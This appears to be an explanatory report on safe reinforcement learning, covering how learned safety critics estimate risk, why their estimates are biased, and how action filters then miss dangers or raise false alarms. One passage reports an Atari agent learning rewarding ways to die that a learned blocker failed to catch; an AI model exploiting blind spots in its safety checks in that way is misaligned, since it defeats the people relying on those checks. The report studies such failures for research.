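# Errors in learned Q-values and the safety of agents that avoid actions predicted to be unsafe

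## What does it mean for an agent to avoid actions that its Q-function predicts to be unsafe?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the action turned out, and it learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain outcomes while it collects reward, such as a robot falling over or an insulin pump driving a patient's blood sugar too low. One common method gives the agent a learned function that predicts how much danger follows from each action, and the agent rejects any action whose predicted danger is above a limit. The function is usually a neural network fitted to experience, so its predictions are never exact, and the agent will sometimes reject a safe action or permit an unsafe one.

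### States, actions and the Q-function

The standard mathematical model here is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes it in full. At each time step, the agent observes a state and picks an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single trips through a maze, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state.

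For example, a robot starts at the edge of a lava field, and its goal is on the far side. A bridge crosses the field in two steps, but on each step the robot has a 10% chance of slipping into the lava, which ends the episode. A detour around the field takes ten steps and is safe. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

The robot can compare the two routes by their return, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward that arrives k steps from now multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes two roles for it. It keeps the sum finite when a task could go on forever, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, for example, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

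The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the detour has a Q-value of about 3.5. The bridge has a Q-value of about 6.6, because the robot gets across 81% of the time and gets its reward after only two steps. A robot that maximises reward alone therefore takes the bridge, and falls in roughly one crossing in five.

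The Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next action. After each step, a learning algorithm computes the right-hand side of this equation, using its current estimate for the next state, and moves its estimate for the earlier state towards the result. Sutton and Barto call this update a backup because it carries information about value back from a later state to an earlier one. Using the learner's own estimate in this way is also called bootstrapping.

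In a small problem, the Q-function is a table. A robot that observes joint angles or camera images encounters too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it and must extrapolate to states missing from its training data. Researchers call such a network a critic, and one that estimates task reward is a reward critic.

### Danger as a second value

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011), which first appeared in a journal in 2005, explains that a large enough penalty for entering error states will generally steer the best policy away from them, but leaves unknown how likely an error still is. In the lava example, where the error is falling off the bridge, a penalty of 18 leaves the robot on the bridge and a penalty of 20 sends it round, but you can't read the 19% chance of falling from either number. Geibel and Wysotzki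 also thought it inappropriate to measure an explosion in a chemical plant on the same scale as the plant's yield when human lives are at stake. They therefore kept risk separate from reward. Their agent maximises reward while keeping its risk, meaning the probability of ever entering an error state, below a threshold that the user picks.

They also showed how to learn this risk. The agent receives a cost of 1 if the episode ends in an error state and a cost of 0 at all other times, with no discounting. Each episode's total cost is then either 1 or 0, and the average total over many episodes is the probability of an error. Risk is therefore a value function with costs in place of rewards, and an agent can learn it with the same kind of backup.

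Two deep-learning papers of 2020 put the idea into the form that the rest of this account uses: Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, and Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. The backup is

Q_C(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_C(s',a')]

where c is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 if it is not, s' is the next state, a' is the next action and E stands for the expected value. In a failure state the formula gives 1. The factor (1 − c) removes everything afterwards because the episode is over, and this is where the formula departs from the ordinary Bellman equation. In any other state, the risk is γ times the risk expected one step later. Q_C is the risk value, and the network that estimates it is the safety critic.

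For the bridge, we can calculate the risk values by working backwards. From the middle, the next step fails with probability 0.1, so the risk value there is 0.1γ. From the start, the first step either fails (probability 0.1) or reaches the middle (probability 0.9), so the risk value is γ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1γ). With γ = 1 this is 0.19, the true probability of falling, but with γ = 0.7 it is 0.114. Discounting gives more distant failures a lower risk value, sometimes drastically so. At γ = 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has a risk value of 0.08. As Thananjeyan and colleagues observe, the risk value is a plain probability of failure only when γ = 1.

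The risk value also depends on the policy that chooses the later actions, so every risk value is defined for a particular policy. Walking up to the edge of a cliff is fairly safe if a careful policy takes over from there, and much less safe if a random one does.

In this report, a higher risk value always means more danger, and the terms "underestimate" and "overestimate" refer to estimates of risk. Other work uses different conventions. Srinivasan and colleagues call their function Q_safe, although large values mean that failure is likely. Some older planning research measures safety as the probability of reaching the goal, so overestimating safety means underestimating risk.

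### Failure probability and cost budgets

Most work on safe reinforcement learning starts from the constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces this framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. The environment gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a set limit. The cost can mark entry into an unsafe state, or it can measure damage or resource use.

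If failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of failure. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose one delivery robot enters a forbidden zone on half of its trips and leaves after one step, while another enters on one trip in a hundred and stays for fifty steps. If each step in the zone has a cost of 1, both robots have an expected cost of 0.5 per trip, so any limit on expected cost allows both or neither, even though the first robot is fifty times as likely to enter the zone on a given trip.

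Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) state in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A cap on the expected count therefore also caps the probability, though it may be a very strict constraint. A cap of 0.1 would reject the second robot even though 99% of its trips avoid unsafe states entirely. The distinction still matters in current robotics. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a well-chosen cost can imply a limit on failure probability but that the two formulations are not equivalent, and they extended their training method to handle both.

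A common way to solve the constrained problem is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight (a Lagrange multiplier) while the policy is over budget. This changes which actions the policy learns to prefer, but an action filter is still needed to check individual actions before the agent carries them out.

### The action filter, step by step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the word "shield" for a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. An action filter in the sense used here is a shield that relies on a learned risk value. The historical example is Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), the method of Srinivasan and colleagues. When their agent has to act in a new task, it goes through these steps:

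1. The policy proposes a number of candidate actions for the current state.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk value of each candidate.
3. The filter masks (that is, rules out) every candidate whose estimated risk is above a threshold, ε.
4. The agent draws one of the remaining candidates at random, with weights that follow the policy's own probabilities.
5. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

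For the lava robot with undiscounted risk, ε = 0.1 rules out the bridge, whose risk is 0.19, and leaves the detour. At ε = 0.2 both routes are allowed, and a policy trained for reward will favour the bridge. The fifth step is important because an action above the threshold can still be taken. In SQRL's experiments, the fallback actions typically steadied the robot and limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode.

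Instead of masking unsafe actions, a shield for continuous actions can project the proposed action onto a permitted one. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a separate recovery policy to lower the estimated risk, and it takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. The executed action then differs from the proposed one, so a task policy that learns only from executed actions may keep proposing the same dangerous action without learning what results from proposing it. To prevent this, they record the outcome under the proposed action when they train the task policy.

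### Pre-training and fine-tuning

SQRL's safety critic learns from examples of failure, so the method divides training into two phases. The first, pre-training, takes place in simulation, with a slow-moving robot, or with a person standing by, so that failures are tolerable. The method needs only a signal for whether a state is a failure, such as "the robot has fallen", and not a list of risky actions. The agent practises an easier version of the task with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that encourages varied behaviour, and the safety critic learns at the same time.

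The critic's estimates turned out to be sensitive to the choice of training data. Early in training the policy takes many unsafe actions, so even a cautious action is often followed by a disaster later in the episode, and a critic trained on all of this data learns to predict danger for nearly every action. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic mainly on recent episodes in which the filter was already in use. They also made the agent prefer actions with estimated risk just below ε, so that it would collect more data near the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions.

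In the fine-tuning phase, the agent starts from the pre-trained policy and moves to the harder target task. The filter now checks every action. The training objective also gains a penalty on estimated risk, with an adjustable weight, which pushes the policy towards actions the filter would accept. The paper proves a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this procedure, in which the critic is exact.

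### What SQRL achieved

The tests covered three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to run at 0.4 without falling. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training, without dropping it.

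On the bridge task, all the methods learned a good policy, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with falls in about 1% of cases. With SQRL, the quadruped fell around 5% of the time during fine-tuning, and it fell about three times as often with soft actor-critic and no safety critic. SQRL also made learning steadier, since fewer episodes ended early in a fall. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but plain soft actor-critic performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to an overly cautious safety policy.

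A further experiment changed only the threshold, ε. With ε = 0.05 the agent took the long way around the lava, and with ε = 0.2 it went straight between the pits, consistently over several trials. So ε does control how much risk the agent takes. The paper's description of 0.2 as a maximum failure probability is harder to accept, because the settings listed for this task include a risk discount of γ = 0.65. At that discount, the two-step bridge from the earlier example would have a risk value of only 0.10, even though the chance of a fall is 19%.

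These results are from 2020, but current research still uses the same kind of filter. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same rule to insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients. Their agent chooses the most valuable dose among those whose predicted risk is under a threshold, or the least risky dose if none qualifies. The predictor looks only a short time ahead. Adult patients spent 82.0% of the time in the target blood-sugar range, the best figure among the methods compared, although two other safe-learning methods were better at preventing low blood sugar in adults. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a critic to evaluate options, which are courses of action that last several steps, in a simulated driving task. When the critic learned while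 the agent was acting, violations were 87% and 83% lower than with the two baselines that also solved the task reliably. With a pre-trained critic, violations were close to zero. *FAITH* (2026), which builds a filter for high-dimensional systems, states that its safety critic's output is a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, because of discounting and approximation error.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

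A filter that relies on an estimate can make two kinds of error. If the safety critic estimates the bridge's risk at 0.05 when the true risk is 0.19, a filter with ε = 0.1 lets the robot walk onto the bridge. Allowing an unsafe action is a missed danger, or false negative. If the critic estimates the harmless detour's risk at 0.3, the filter blocks the detour. Blocking a safe action is a false alarm, or false positive.

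At the beginning of SQRL's training, its critic predicted that most actions would lead to failure, so it rejected most of the safe ones, including those that would have led to more reward. Srinivasan and colleagues worked around these false alarms by computing the critic's training targets with next actions from the unfiltered policy, although in theory those actions should have come from the filtered one.

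## Where do errors in learned action values come from, and which way do they lean?

SQRL's critic overestimated risk at the start of training, but safety critics often underestimate it. One reason is statistical: an agent that searches for the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to find one whose estimate is too low. Other errors come from the training data and can raise or lower the estimate.

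### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Researchers first studied the statistical effect with rewards. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the training target for an action includes the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this maximum is too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and taking the maximum tends to select those that are too high.

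An agent that wants to stay safe takes a minimum instead, so the bias changes sign. To see why, take the action with the lowest true risk. The minimum of all the estimates can't be higher than the estimate for this particular action, which is right on average. Therefore

E[min_a (Q_C(s,a) + noise_a)] ≤ min_a Q_C(s,a)

and the two sides are equal only if the noise never moves another action below the truly safest one. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give this inequality for learned costs and consider the bias a key cause of the safety violations that agents commit during training.

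Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's estimates carry independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The smallest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages 0.10 − 1.54 × 0.05, or about 0.023. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate is on average less than a quarter of the true risk, even though each of the ten estimates is unbiased. With only two actions, the lowest estimate would average 0.072.

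Thrun and Schwartz calculated the bias for noise spread evenly between −b and b. If n actions have the same true value, their errors divide this interval, on average, into n + 1 equal gaps, so the largest error averages b(n − 1)/(n + 1). That is b/3 for two actions and 0.82b for ten. The bias is largest when the true values are equal, and it disappears when one action is so much better than the rest that the noise can't change which one looks best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

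They also acknowledged that the errors of a real function approximator are generally not independent, but this doesn't matter much for the direction of the bias. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a version of the result for rewards that doesn't assume independence. Applied to risk, it implies that if the ten estimates average exactly 0.10 and have a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the lowest is at most 0.083, however the errors are related.

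The highest learned action value can be too high even when the training data contain no random noise. In one demonstration by van Hasselt and colleagues, all ten actions had the same true value as each other in any given state. They fitted a separate polynomial to each action, using the exact true values at a handful of states, with a different pair of states missing for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value in almost every state. A more flexible polynomial matched every data point but had larger errors between the points and a larger upward bias. Neural networks are very flexible, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a critic is accurate elsewhere.

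If a reward critic's error is the same for all actions, it does no harm because the best action still ranks first. An action filter compares each action's predicted risk with a fixed threshold, so the same kind of error can change which actions it allows. If the critic underestimates every risk by 0.05, some unsafe actions will pass even though the critic ranks them all correctly.

Safe agents usually have both a reward critic and a cost critic, and the biases of the two add up. A common training objective is estimated reward minus a weighted estimate of cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) notes that this objective favours actions whose reward is overestimated and whose cost is underestimated. The lava bridge is an example. It has a high reward and a high risk, so slightly underestimating the risk is enough to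 make it the agent's first choice.

### How bootstrapping spreads the error

The bias would be less serious if it stayed in one state, but bootstrapping carries it back to earlier ones.

The robot might always reach the state with ten actions of risk 0.10 from an earlier state, with no danger on the way. Without discounting, the true risk in the earlier state is then also 0.10. But if the critic's target uses the lowest estimate among the next actions, the target averages 0.023. If the earlier state also has ten equivalent actions, with fresh noise of the same size, the lowest estimate there averages −0.054, or would be near 0 if the network's output must lie between 0 and 1. Either way, the estimates no longer reflect the one-in-ten chance of disaster two steps ahead.

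If each minimum lowers the estimate by β, the total error approaches β/(1 − γ) far from the source, which is about 3β at γ = 0.7 and 100β at γ = 0.99. Risk can't fall below zero, so at worst a safety critic predicts no danger at all. Reward estimates have no such limit. In an experiment with a simulated robot, Thrun and Schwartz often saw one type of network overestimate values by 10 or more, when the largest possible reward was 1.

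Each training step moves an estimate only a little towards its target, so the error builds up slowly. *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect of a single update on the reward critic of a safe agent. To a first approximation, the added error is the bias of the maximum multiplied by γ, the learning rate and a factor that depends on the network's gradient. The learning rate is often below 0.001, so one update adds very little error, but over many thousands of updates the estimate gradually approaches the biased target.

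Bootstrapping also passes on errors that have nothing to do with a minimum. A neural network never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so after each update some gap remains between an estimate and its target. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that the estimate equals the true value minus the expected discounted sum of all these gaps along the agent's future path. In terms of risk,

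estimated risk = true risk − E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

where δₖ is the amount by which the estimate k steps ahead falls short of its own target. Random gaps tend to cancel, but gaps that lean one way accumulate. If every estimate is 0.01 below its target for twenty steps, the first one is 0.20 too low without discounting, which is more than the whole risk of the lava bridge. At γ = 0.7 the error is only 0.03, although discounting at that rate also hides distant dangers.

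Underestimates of risk spread more easily than overestimates. The policy avoids actions with a high estimated risk, so those actions seldom appear in the targets for earlier states. It chooses actions with a low estimated risk, so errors in those estimates enter the targets. Fujimoto and colleagues make the same argument for rewards, where overestimates spread more easily, and Gao and colleagues apply it to costs.

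### The same bias without a minimum

SQRL's risk backup averages over the policy's next actions instead of taking a minimum, so it avoids the problem as long as the policy isn't trained on the critic's output. Many methods do train a policy on that output. SQRL does so during fine-tuning, and Thananjeyan and colleagues train their recovery policy this way.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved for rewards that this kind of training brings the bias back. For risk, the argument runs as follows. Start with the current policy and improve it in two ways, with a small step each time. Policy A comes from following the critic's estimates downhill, and policy B from following the true risk function, which the learner doesn't know. Then, on average,

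estimated risk of A ≤ estimated risk of B ≤ true risk of B ≤ true risk of A

The first inequality holds because policy A lowers the estimated risk fastest. The last holds because policy B lowers the true risk fastest. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not already overestimate the risk of B. Under this assumption, the critic underestimates the risk of A, which is the policy the agent will use.

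Training the policy is itself a search for the actions with the lowest predicted risk. If the critic underestimates the risk of some actions, training moves the policy towards them, and the critic's next targets then include those underestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues warn about this feedback loop, in which a faulty critic rates a bad action highly and the next policy update reinforces the action.

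They also found this bias in practice when they trained DDPG, a widely used algorithm of this type, on two simulated walking robots. Its average value estimate was clearly higher than the returns from 1,000 episodes. Gao and colleagues measured the corresponding underestimation in cost critics. The classic remedy for overestimated reward values is Double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to select an action and another to evaluate it.

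Designers can try to prevent the bias by violating the assumption in the middle of the proof. If the critic already tends to overestimate risk, the proof no longer applies and the bias need not appear.

### Too few failures in the data

Good agents seldom fail, so their safety critics have few failures to learn from. Suppose an action leads to failure 1% of the time and the agent has tried it 50 times. There is about a 60% chance that it never failed, in which case a critic that matched the data would estimate the risk at zero. One failure in 50 tries would give an estimate of 2%, and more failures would give higher ones, so the average over many agents is correct even though most agents' estimates are too low. If the agent can choose among several such actions, it will prefer those that have not failed yet.

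*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies the extreme case, a data set with no failures. Every recorded cost is then 0, so a critic that outputs 0 for every action satisfies the risk backup perfectly, and no amount of training on such data will correct the mistake. The paper's method therefore also gives the learner a description of the constraint.

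When some failures are available, a designer can get more training examples from each one. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, using a simulated four-legged robot that may stumble for several steps before it falls. They label a state unsafe if the robot falls within a fixed number of steps, so a single fall provides many unsafe examples. They give less weight to examples further from the fall, where the labels are less reliable because the robot might still have recovered.

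### Unfamiliar actions

A critic must often evaluate actions that are missing from its data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They arise when the data contain a transition from state s to state s', but the policy proposes a next action a' that does not appear in the data for s'. The training target for the action taken in s then depends on the critic's guess at the value of a' in s'.

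The learner's guess about an unfamiliar action may be too high or too low. Searching for the lowest value biases the result downward, because the search covers many unfamiliar actions and some of the guesses will be far too low. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe this problem for a critic that predicts the worst future violation instead of a probability. If training takes the minimum over all possible actions, it includes out-of-distribution ones and underestimates the hazard. They instead approximate the minimum over actions that appear in the data.

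Extrapolation error is usually considered a problem for agents that learn from a fixed data set. An agent that acts while it learns is less exposed, because it tries the actions it favours and collects data about them. *For SALE* (2023) still reports extrapolation error in an agent of this kind. Its critic received a learned description of the state and action made up of 256 numbers, while the original action had only 8. *For SALE* suggests that the error arises because unseen actions look much more distinct from familiar ones in the larger description.

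A filter that blocks actions predicted to be unsafe also prevents the agent from correcting overestimates of risk, because the agent never gets the data that would show a block was unnecessary. The agent can correct an underestimate by trying the action, but this may cause an accident.

An experiment on a real robot arm shows how much the choice of actions in the training data can matter. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted the arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The usual training method fills the data with the actions of a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag, but the filter has to evaluate the actions of a different policy that is trying to do the task. When the researchers commanded an unsafe lift without any filter, the arm spilled sweets every time. With a filter whose critic was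 trained in the usual way, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. A critic trained on equal shares of data from both policies led to fewer spills.

### Data from an earlier policy

Even when the data contain the right actions, the recorded outcomes may be out of date, because the policy that produced them has since changed. Suppose a robot steps onto a ledge beside the lava. Early in training its movements are nearly random, and it falls from the ledge half the time. Later it moves carefully and falls 1% of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of early and late visits, the robot falls in 25.5% of them. A critic that learns from these outcomes will overestimate the current risk by a factor of about 25, and a filter with ε = 0.1 will block a step that is now fairly safe.

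Policy mismatch occurs when a critic's estimates reflect a different policy from the one the agent now follows, and it can bias those estimates in either direction. After reckless early training, the critic overestimates danger and produces false alarms. A critic trained on a slow, careful robot may instead underestimate the danger of the same movements once the robot has learned to run.

Bootstrapping partly solves policy mismatch because the learner can replace the recorded next action with one sampled from the current policy at the recorded next state. The estimate then reflects the current policy's behaviour, provided that the critic is accurate for the new action. But the data may not include that action, so bootstrapping can introduce extrapolation error.

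As a remedy, Srinivasan and colleagues propose that SQRL evaluate the filtered policy. The risk value is then the chance of failure when the filter also checks every later action, so reckless actions that the filter would block no longer make a cautious step look dangerous.

Suppose that in the next state the unfiltered policy picks an action with a risk of 0.5 one time in five, and otherwise an action with a risk of 0.02. Without discounting, the risk of the step that leads there is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116. With ε = 0.1, the filter removes the dangerous action, which lowers the risk of the earlier step to 0.02 and makes that step acceptable.

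However, the definition is circular because the filter relies on the critic it helps to train, and SQRL's training targets fell back on the unfiltered policy. In the example, this gives 0.116 instead of 0.02, so the errors lean towards false alarms rather than missed dangers. In a comparison on the four-legged robot, continuing to train the critic reduced the average frequency of falls during pre-training and significantly increased reward during fine-tuning, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to less pessimistic estimates.

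### Forgotten failures

Agents normally train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that discards old records as new ones arrive. Once an agent has learned to avoid an accident, records of that accident drop out of the buffer. Even if the buffer keeps everything, their share of it shrinks toward zero. The network then adjusts to fit the safe data, and its estimate for the old danger can drift because little or no accident data remains to correct it.

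*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a simple game. A player on a hill can move left or right, earns more reward higher up, and dies by going over the edge. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, soon learned to turn back before the edge. With further training, it began always moving uphill, and the player died again. This network estimated reward, but for a safety critic, which estimates risk, the equivalent error is an underestimate.

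Showing the network its accidents more often did not help. With a second network that predicted whether an accident would happen within a few steps, the players stopped dying within 14 runs. The second network's output was subtracted from the reward network's targets, and half of its training examples came from its own permanent store of states that came before accidents. In 2026, Ju and colleagues still consider forgetting a problem. They keep unsafe examples in a separate buffer and use a fixed proportion of them in every training batch, so that the critic misses fewer dangers.

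Oversampling failures makes them look more common than they are. Suppose 1% of all states lead to an accident, and oversampling raises their share of the training data to half. For a state of average risk, a classifier that fits this data perfectly will predict a 50% chance of an accident, although the true chance is 1%. Unless someone corrects the output, a threshold of ε = 0.1 no longer corresponds to a 10% risk.

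Old failures are also likely to come from the early, reckless policies that cause policy mismatch. SQRL relies on recent episodes, which limits the mismatch but makes its critic more likely to forget old failures. Keeping the old accidents leads to more false alarms, but discarding them risks missing the same dangers later.

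## What does the agent do when its estimate of danger is too low or too high?

An agent that depends on a safety critic can act unsafely most of the time even if the critic catches 90% of dangerous actions. The agent seeks reward, and the actions with the highest reward are often close to dangerous ones. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets good feedback for a close shave. The feedback encourages closer contact at a steeper angle, and going slightly beyond what gives the best shave causes an accident.

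### Reward leads the agent to missed dangers

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions in a state. Ninety are safe, and the filter allows all of them. The other ten are unsafe but have the highest rewards, and the critic misses each one independently with probability 0.1. On average, the filter allows one unsafe action, so an agent that picked at random among the allowed actions would act unsafely about 1% of the time.

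Suppose a state has ten unsafe actions, each with a higher reward than any safe action, and the critic independently flags each one with probability 0.9. The filter blocks all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so an agent that maximises reward acts unsafely in about 65% of such states. To reduce this to 1%, the critic would have to miss only about one unsafe action in a thousand.

The chance that the critic misses at least one of the ten actions depends on how often its misses coincide. It ranges from 10%, if the critic always misses all ten together or none of them, to 100%, if no two misses ever coincide. A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar actions, so ten nearly identical movements add less risk than ten very different ones.

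The same thing can happen outside reinforcement learning when engineers fit a constraint to data and then search for the best solution that satisfies it. According to *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), the search can systematically exploit small errors in the fitted constraint, producing solutions that often violate the real one.

Over millions of steps, a learning agent can also seek out dangers that its estimate misses. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person block an agent's dangerous moves in Atari games for a few hours, then trained a neural network, the blocker, to take over. In the game Road Runner, the agent eventually found rewarding ways to die that the blocker didn't detect.

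### When the filter rejects every action

If no candidate action passes the filter, SQRL takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) samples up to 100 actions and always takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even when some are under the threshold.

The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, as the previous section showed. This does no harm if all the candidates are equally dangerous, but it does if the critic has blind spots. Suppose ε = 0.1 and 99% of the candidates have a true risk of 0.2, which the critic estimates correctly. The other 1% have a true risk of 0.9, but the critic puts it at 0.15. No candidate passes, and the fallback picks a blind spot whenever the sample contains one:

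| Candidates sampled | Chance of picking a blind spot | Average true risk of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.64 |

Sampling more candidates makes this agent three times as dangerous. Sampling more would help if the critic were accurate. If 1% of the candidates were truly safe and the critic recognised them, the chance of finding one would rise from 1% to 63% in the same way. *GEM* (2026) makes a similar point about reward critics. A designer can use more computation on a trained agent by sampling more candidates, but each extra candidate makes it more likely that the critic mistakenly gives one a good score and the agent picks it.

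The agent also tends to use the fallback when the critic is least reliable. A state where every action looks dangerous is often one the agent has seldom visited, so the critic has little data about it.

### Blocked routes and unfinished tasks

Now suppose someone puts railings on the lava bridge, so that crossing is perfectly safe, but the critic still estimates the risk at 0.2. With ε = 0.05, the filter blocks the bridge and the robot takes the detour. At γ = 0.9, this false alarm reduces the robot's return from 8.1 to about 3.5.

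If the critic also estimates the detour's risk at 0.2, the robot can't reach the goal. If standing still passes the filter, the robot stands at the edge of the lava until the episode ends. If the critic estimates the risk of standing still at 0.06, no action passes, and the fallback makes the robot stand still anyway. In both cases the robot has no accidents but its return is 0, so someone who counted only accidents would think the filter was working very well.

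A long route is more likely to be blocked by a false alarm because the filter has to allow every step. If each safe step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm and there is no way around a blocked step, the two-step bridge is open about 90% of the time and the ten-step detour only about 60%. A filter with many false alarms can therefore block a long, safe route and allow a short one whose danger the critic underestimates.

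*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) compares how different errors affect a planner that must steer around an obstacle and stay inside a boundary. Errors in the estimated safety margins made the planner too cautious. When the margins were exact but its model of its own movement had an 80% speed error, the planner violated each constraint several times. Random errors in a safety estimate can therefore mainly cause false alarms rather than accidents, perhaps because a plan has many steps and one bad estimate can rule out the whole plan.

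In systems that give control to a separate safety policy, a false alarm can last. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the safety policy takes over when estimated risk exceeds one threshold, and the goal-seeking policy regains control only when the estimated risk of its own proposed action falls below another. If the critic kept overestimating that action's risk, the safety policy would stay in control and the agent would never reach its goal.

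Designers can use the agent's failure at the task as a sign that the filter is too strict. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it until the agent can learn the task.

### Why false alarms last

An accident can expose an underestimate of danger, but an overestimate can last because the filter blocks the action that would correct it.

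For example, suppose a critic estimates risk by dividing the number of failures by the number of tries, and ε = 0.05. An action with a true risk of 0.02 should pass. But if it fails at least once in the first 19 tries, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98^19, or about 32%, the estimate rises above 0.05 and the filter blocks the action permanently. For an action with a true risk of 0.2, the chance of a block within 19 tries is 99%. The filter therefore blocks almost every action this dangerous after one accident each, but it also blocks nearly a third of the safe ones.

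An underestimate can also last a long time if accidents are rare. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident takes, on average, a thousand tries to cause the first one.

Researchers who study human behaviour call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones as well. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) used the effect to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk. Their caution might come from how they learn, even if they don't dislike risk.

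The original theory assumed that a learner stops trying an option after a bad experience. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that a bias remains even if the learner only tries the option less often. In one example, payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all its samples is then −0.141, because later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the learner stopped sampling after a bad start, as with an action filter, the same formula would give −0.235. For a safety critic, underestimating a payoff corresponds to overestimating a risk.

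*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning. Many algorithms deliberately use low estimates of reward. The policy then concentrates on the actions that still look best and stops sampling those that would show the estimate to be wrong. When an estimate is too high, the agent tries the action and corrects the estimate.

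McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found what looks like a self-sustaining overestimate of danger in a simulated maze. The short path to the goal usually costs 2, but it costs 20 in episodes when a guard is there. The long path always costs 4. The agent had to keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes below 5, so it should have taken the long path. An existing risk-averse algorithm learned to take it in 60% of runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in 30% of runs when the guard appeared 10% of the time. The agent could also get stuck and take neither path, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to an overestimate of the long path's cost.

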